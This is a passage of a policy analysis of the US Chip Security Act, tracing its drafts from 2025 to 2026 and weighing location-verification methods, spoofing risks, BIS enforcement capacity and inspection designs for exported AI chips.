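Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the House bill in May 2025. The *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. Licence holders also had to tell BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere its licence didn't allow.

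A marked-up draft from July 2025, published by the House Rules Committee, loosened the wording. It required chips to be "secured by" a security mechanism rather than "outfitted with" one, and it counted on-site audits, which can secure a chip without changing it. By August, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) had extended the deadline to one year.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*, though Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. The previous week's indictment of a co-founder of Super Micro, a server builder, had given the bill new urgency.

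Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes the approved bill as a mandate for location verification and reporting. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) gives a broader account, in which BIS would require exporters to use security mechanisms that might include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. A legal attestation is a company's signed statement, not the cryptographic proof that a chip produces.

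In June, Huizenga proposed adding the bill to the annual defence bill through his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which sets out the options in more detail. The table compares the amendment with the original bill.

| Provision | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What a mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Show whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
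| Ways to comply | Any feasible and appropriate form of location verification | Audits or inventories, signed statements from trusted companies, timing, or other mechanisms the Secretary accepts |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible evidence of a wrong location | The final rule may require a report whenever a check fails to rule out diversion |
| Penalties | None of its own | Those of existing export-control law |

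A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary adds. A mechanism could therefore meet the June standard without distinguishing Singapore from Kuala Lumpur, even if moving a chip between them violated the chip's licence.

The Secretary could now choose whether to include the reporting duty in the final rule, but the duty itself became stricter. If it was included, a company would have to report a failed check even without evidence that the chip had moved. The rule would have to give the company a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before reporting.

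Most of the year is for writing the rule. If the June text became law on 31 December 2026, the Secretary would have to send Congress a report on suitable mechanisms by 29 July 2027, propose regulations by 27 September and issue a final rule by the end of the year. The requirement would apply to chips already abroad only when somebody re-exported them or transferred them within a country. However, the Secretary could verify the location of any exported covered chip and keep a registry of chips, locations and users.

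The June text doesn't direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a set area), or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. These clauses limit what the bill requires but don't ban such features, and the Secretary's other powers under export-control law remain in place.

Senate leaders planned to add the bill to their own defence bill, according to a July news report (reproduced in Office of Sen. Banks, *Tech*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The Korea Times reported in November that the Senate version included the Chip Security Act but that the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export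 controls in defense bill*, 2026).

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill in the final defence package. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bill had changed little and that the package could appear within days. Congress still had to pass the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The bill could still be removed late in the process, since lobbying led by Nvidia and backed by the White House got another chip bill taken out of the 2025 package.

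### Meeting the wording and achieving the purpose

A method could satisfy the law without stopping much smuggling. The 2025 text made this easy because it set no minimum level of security. A company could have argued that an ordinary GPS receiver was feasible and appropriate, even though equipment costing about $200 can spoof one.

The list of named mechanisms in the June text includes neither satellite positions nor network evidence. Each would have to qualify under a final, open-ended category for mechanisms or combinations that can "verifiably demonstrate with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

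"Significant confidence" needs a definition. If 5% of chips have been diverted, a verifier can be 95% confident that any given chip has not been, without checking anything. In the earlier example, a satellite report from a permitted country raised that confidence only to 96%. A better standard would limit how often a diverted chip passes when its operator is trying to deceive the verifier. In the same example, 80% of diverted chips passed the satellite check and 5% passed the timing test.

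The hardware clause is a bigger obstacle for satellite positions than for address lookup, which needs only software. The bill covers servers as well as chips, so even a satellite receiver on a plug-in card might count as a physical change. A separate receiver with a roof antenna arguably wouldn't, but it provides weaker evidence of where the chip is. A company could also install a receiver voluntarily.

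The date attached to "feasible and appropriate" may also matter. If the bill becomes law before Galileo's Signal Authentication Service starts in 2027, a strict reader could exclude the service from the first rule. The Secretary could consider it later, because the June text requires a review of possible improvements within two years and then every year for three more years.

The answers also depend on the operator, because the June text lets the Secretary set requirements that vary by region and company. The table gives a judgement for each class of operator, first on the wording and then on the purpose.

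| Operator | Asset-reported alone | Topology-based alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial, such as a US cloud company | Could qualify. Would reveal mistakes and moves by dishonest staff | Could qualify. Would reveal the same problems, but with more false alarms from address lookup | Could qualify. Each method would help explain the other's errors |
| Covertly adversarial, such as a shell company | Hard to justify. Relayed signals would defeat it | Address lookup is hard to justify, because a proxy would defeat it. A carrier's record might qualify if the modem is sealed into the server | Might qualify with a carrier's record and inspections. Would catch careless smugglers and some careful ones |
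| Openly adversarial, such as a hostile state | Shouldn't qualify. Wouldn't work | Shouldn't qualify. Wouldn't work |

The methods qualify most easily for US-headquartered companies, but they add least there because those companies were never the main smuggling risk. Such a company can comply by periodically signing statements that all its chips are accounted for, provided the Secretary is satisfied that it keeps secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. It might choose location reports because they're cheaper than a manual inventory.

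Shell companies are a greater risk, and the evidence that either method alone would work against them is weak. Using both helps only to the extent that spoofing one doesn't also spoof the other. A Secretary who accepted a GPS report and an address lookup from a new distributor in Malaysia would probably satisfy the wording of the mandate but do little to achieve its purpose.

The named mechanisms can fail in the same way. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly showed auditors dummy servers. The June text doesn't require an inspector to switch a server on, so counting servers and reading their labels could satisfy the law even if every server was a replica.

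### Should the law choose a method?

Some critics argue that the 2025 text was too vague to work. It required location verification without a security standard, penalties or money for enforcement. If better methods weren't on sale when the bill passed, companies could install insecure ones, and officials might trust locations that smugglers were faking. Critics have proposed four main changes:

1. Make delay-based geolocation the default, and let a company use another method if it gives a good reason in writing.
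2. Require tamper-evident hardware and better protection for chips' keys.
3. Describe the chip registry in detail and protect it from hackers.
4. Give BIS more money to enforce the law.

The first proposal has a partial precedent in the Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020, which requires a federal standards agency to set minimum security requirements for connected devices that the government uses. Agencies can get exceptions for national security, for research, or where another effective method secures the device. The precedent is only partial because a government can refuse to buy an insecure device, while the operator of an exported chip already has the chip and may want it to be insecure.

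Threshold cryptography protects a key by splitting it among several systems, so that a thief has to break into a minimum number of them to use it. But a chip that holds only one part of the key can't sign a reply to a location check without contacting another machine, and the added delay makes the reply weaker evidence of where the chip is. Another protection is hardware that shuts down when it detects tampering, but an attacker could trigger the shutdown in an honest owner's data centre.

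The June text lists timing as an option but not as the default. Evidence of tampering could trigger a report, but the text doesn't require tamper-evident hardware, and the registry remains optional. The text now fills the gap on penalties by treating violations as violations of the Export Control Reform Act, the main US export-control law. It provides no money, so any new staff would depend on a later decision by Congress.

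Supporters prefer to leave the choice of method open. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga says the bill would spread the best existing security practices and encourage new technology. *Action Alert* (2026), from the advocacy group FDD Action, describes the duty in general terms, as technical measures to detect and prevent smuggling. According to Transformer, the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called on the government to explore both new and existing location features.

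A law that named one method could go out of date. If Congress had required GPS in 2025, companies might have bought receivers that can't check the satellites' signals, just before Galileo introduced a way to do so. A law that required timing alone would be awkward for isolated data centres and sites near borders.

Congress could set a required level of security without choosing the method. For example, it could require that no more than 5% of diverted chips pass verification in tests by an independent team with physical control of the hardware. A satellite system, a carrier's record or a timing system could then qualify by passing the same test. The June text already requires the Secretary to estimate, in later reviews, what it would cost to defeat each method at scale. These estimates would be more useful before the first rule, because installed systems will be expensive for companies to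 replace.

### Who pays for compliance

Chip companies object that most of the burden would fall on honest firms, which would install the software, answer questions and explain failed checks, while a shell company that planned to disappear would do as little as possible. Eastland reports that an industry group including Nvidia had also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since announced that it will require its own location software at AI cloud companies outside the US. This weakens the claim about feasibility, but not the objection that honest firms would carry most of the burden.

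The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects the cost to companies that don't need an export licence to stay below $214 million a year, the threshold for a significant mandate on the private sector. This estimate covers only those companies' duty to provide information on request. It leaves out the main cost to licensed exporters, because CBO doesn't count new licence conditions as mandates when nobody is entitled to a licence.

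The direct cost of timing is probably small, about $12.50 per chip each year on the higher estimate. False alarms could cost more. If an employee earning $60 an hour needed two hours to explain one failed check, that would cost $120, as much as almost ten years of timing for that chip.

Supporters argue that exporters would get something in return. The 2025 text stated a hope that reliable checks would lead to looser controls and to larger, faster shipments to partner countries. The June text calls for the Secretary to recommend such changes but doesn't guarantee any. An honest firm would therefore pay from the start for a benefit that might never come. Faster licences for companies with a good record would make the exchange fairer.

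### How many alarms could BIS investigate?

BIS has few people to investigate failed location checks. CBO estimates that the bill would require ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 each a year, or $12 million in total through 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate includes no staff to investigate large numbers of failed checks.

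The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose one million exported chips are where they should be, at 1,000 sites with 1,000 chips each, and a verifier checks every chip once a month. Another 50,000 chips have gone to China in 100 shipments of 500. BIS has ten investigators who each close one case a week for 50 weeks a year, so it can handle 500 cases a year.

The table uses the error rates from the earlier examples and assumes that the chips in a diverted shipment all pass or all fail. The third column treats every failed check as a separate, random error. The fourth assumes that failures affect whole sites, the same ones every month, and that BIS opens one case per site.

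| Evidence | Honest chips that fail a check | False alarms a year, counted by chip | False cases a year, counted by site | Diverted shipments detected, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | 0.1% | 12,000 | 1 | 20 |
| Address lookup | 1% | 120,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Timing | 10% | 1,200,000 | 100 | 95 |

If BIS investigated each satellite alarm separately, it would need 240 investigators, who would cost $57.6 million a year at CBO's average. Address lookup would require ten times as many. If the errors affect whole sites, even timing produces only 195 cases, 95 of them real, which ten investigators could manage.

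In practice, some errors would be random and others would recur at the same site. A repeat check removes most of the random ones. If an alarm required a satellite position to be wrong on two unrelated occasions, the 12 million checks would produce about 12 false alarms instead of 12,000. Repeating an IP address lookup doesn't help, because the database will return the same wrong country. But a single explanation, such as a lease showing that a company in Hong Kong owns the addresses, would let BIS clear the whole site until something changes.

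The final rule should therefore define an alarm as a repeated failure and group failures by site. It should also require the exporter or an independent verifier to do the first round of checking. Otherwise BIS could receive more reports than it can handle, even if every company complied fully.

### When a chip stops reporting

Chips that stop reporting would probably cause more alarms than chips that report the wrong location. If 1% of the million honest chips broke down each month, 10,000 would stop reporting, spread across almost every site. That would be too many to treat each one as a suspected smuggling case.

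BIS could instead look for sites where unusually many chips stop reporting. A site with 1,000 chips would lose ten to breakdowns in an average month. If the breakdowns were independent, it would lose more than 20 in only about one month in 600. Flagging sites above 20 would therefore produce fewer than 20 false alarms a year across 1,000 such sites. Real breakdowns would not all be independent, because a faulty server can stop eight chips from reporting at once, so BIS would have to set the limit from actual repair records.

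A patient smuggler could stay below the limit. If a site normally lost ten chips a month and its owner sold five more each month, the total would look ordinary, but the owner would have sold 60 chips after a year. The owner should therefore have to keep broken chips for inspection, return them to the manufacturer or prove they were destroyed.

If a chip fails to report its location, the law should require its holder to account for it, but shouldn't treat the missing report as proof of diversion. The cause may be a power cut, a broken network or a delayed data centre, and a criminal conviction under US export-control law requires proof that the violation was wilful. But a licence can require its holder to produce the chip or explain what happened to it. Failing to do so would itself be a violation, and BIS wouldn't have to prove that the chip had been diverted.

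The time limit should depend on how many chips stop reporting. Thirty days is reasonable for one broken chip but far too long for a whole shipment, which can reach China within a few weeks, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case. If 500 chips stopped reporting on the same day, or never started, an inspector should be able to visit within days. An owner who planned to store servers could declare the warehouse in advance and accept inspections there.

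A dissolved shell company can't account for missing chips, so the rule would need a consequence for somebody still in business, such as a pause in the seller's shipments to the same distributor until the chips are found. This would give sellers a reason to check their customers, but it would also punish some sellers who had been deceived.

### Gambling sites and fishing vessels

Governments already require location checks in other industries, such as US online gambling, where a bet that is legal in New Jersey may be illegal in New York. A 2006 federal law restricts internet gambling payments but exempts bets within a state if, among other conditions, the state requires location checks reasonably designed to keep out people outside the state. New Jersey requires gambling sites to check a player's location at login and at approved intervals afterwards, and to refuse bets from outside the permitted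 area.

Gambling companies usually locate players by combining satellite positions, Wi-Fi, mobile networks and internet addresses, much as a verifier could for chips. Their software also checks for VPNs, for programs that fake a phone's position, and for tools that let somebody control a computer from another state. It blocks the bet if it can't confirm the player's location.

That last step makes gambling a poor model for chips. A gambling site controls the service, so a player who doesn't report a location can't bet, and the regulator loses nothing. An exported chip keeps working whether or not it reports, and a rule that disabled it for not reporting would be the kill switch that the June text avoids requiring. A player also has much less reason to cheat, since driving to New Jersey is cheaper than building a relay. The federal standard is still useful because it requires a check that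 is reasonably designed to work, not one that is impossible to defeat.

Fishing vessels are a closer analogy for AI chips because the operator controls the equipment and can profit from hiding its location. Under EU rules from 2011, satellite devices on larger vessels had to report positions accurate to within 500 m with 99% confidence, at least once every two hours. Captains had to keep the antenna unobstructed and the power on. If the device failed, the captain had to send the position by other means every four hours, and the vessel couldn't leave port again until the authorities were satisfied that the device worked.

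These rules handle missing reports well. A failure to report isn't proof of illegal fishing, but it immediately creates another duty and eventually keeps the vessel in port. A chip rule could likewise require a site that stops reporting to provide daily photographs or carrier records, and hold its next delivery until the reports resume.

However, a vessel has a clear view of the sky and must eventually return to port, where an inspector can examine the device. Patrol aircraft and radar satellites may also find a vessel that has stopped reporting. A chip is indoors, can be removed from the server that carries its receiver, and never has to return to a place the regulator controls. A vessel-style mandate for chips would therefore require inspectors to visit data centres.

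### Corroboration and inspection

A workable mandate could use the two methods to decide where inspectors should go, without treating either as proof that a chip is where it should be:

1. At the sale, the exporter enters each chip's public key, owner and authorised site in a registry.
2. Each month, the chip signs a reply to a random challenge. The verifier looks up the address it came from and compares it with the networks the owner has declared.
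3. At riskier sites, such as those of new distributors, the owner also installs a sealed unit with a satellite receiver and a mobile modem, and the carrier sends its records straight to the verifier.
4. If the evidence conflicts, the verifier repeats the check and asks the owner for an explanation.
5. If the conflict remains, or too many chips go silent, an inspector visits at short notice.
6. Inspectors also visit a random selection of sites where all the evidence agrees.

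The last step is essential because a careful smuggler will make the evidence agree. In the illustration above, suppose alarms take up 100 of the 500 cases that BIS can handle, and a random visit takes an investigator two weeks. The remaining time is enough for 200 visits a year, so each of the 1,000 sites has a 20% chance of a visit in any year and 49% over three years. That might deter an intermediary who fears prosecution, but not one who expects to close the company within six months. New customers should therefore get their first visit soon after delivery.

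The visits also have to be harder to fool than the audits in the Super Micro allegations. The inspector should choose chips from the registry, ask the owner to switch them on, and then check their signatures. Even a replica could pass if it relayed the challenges to the real chip in another country. The inspector could prevent this by connecting a laptop directly to the server, disconnecting every other cable and looking for hidden radios. A quick reply would be further evidence that the real chip was nearby.

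The design would fit the June text, which allows combinations of mechanisms and lets the Secretary vary them by company and region. The sealed unit is the part least certain to fit because of the hardware clause, but the owner could install it beside the servers without altering them. If the Secretary couldn't require it, owners could choose between the unit and more frequent inspections.

Timing could replace address lookup in the second step once the software is ready. In the illustration, it would detect far more of the diverted shipments but also wrongly flag up to 100 honest sites. Satellite positions and carrier records could help investigators decide which flagged sites to visit first.
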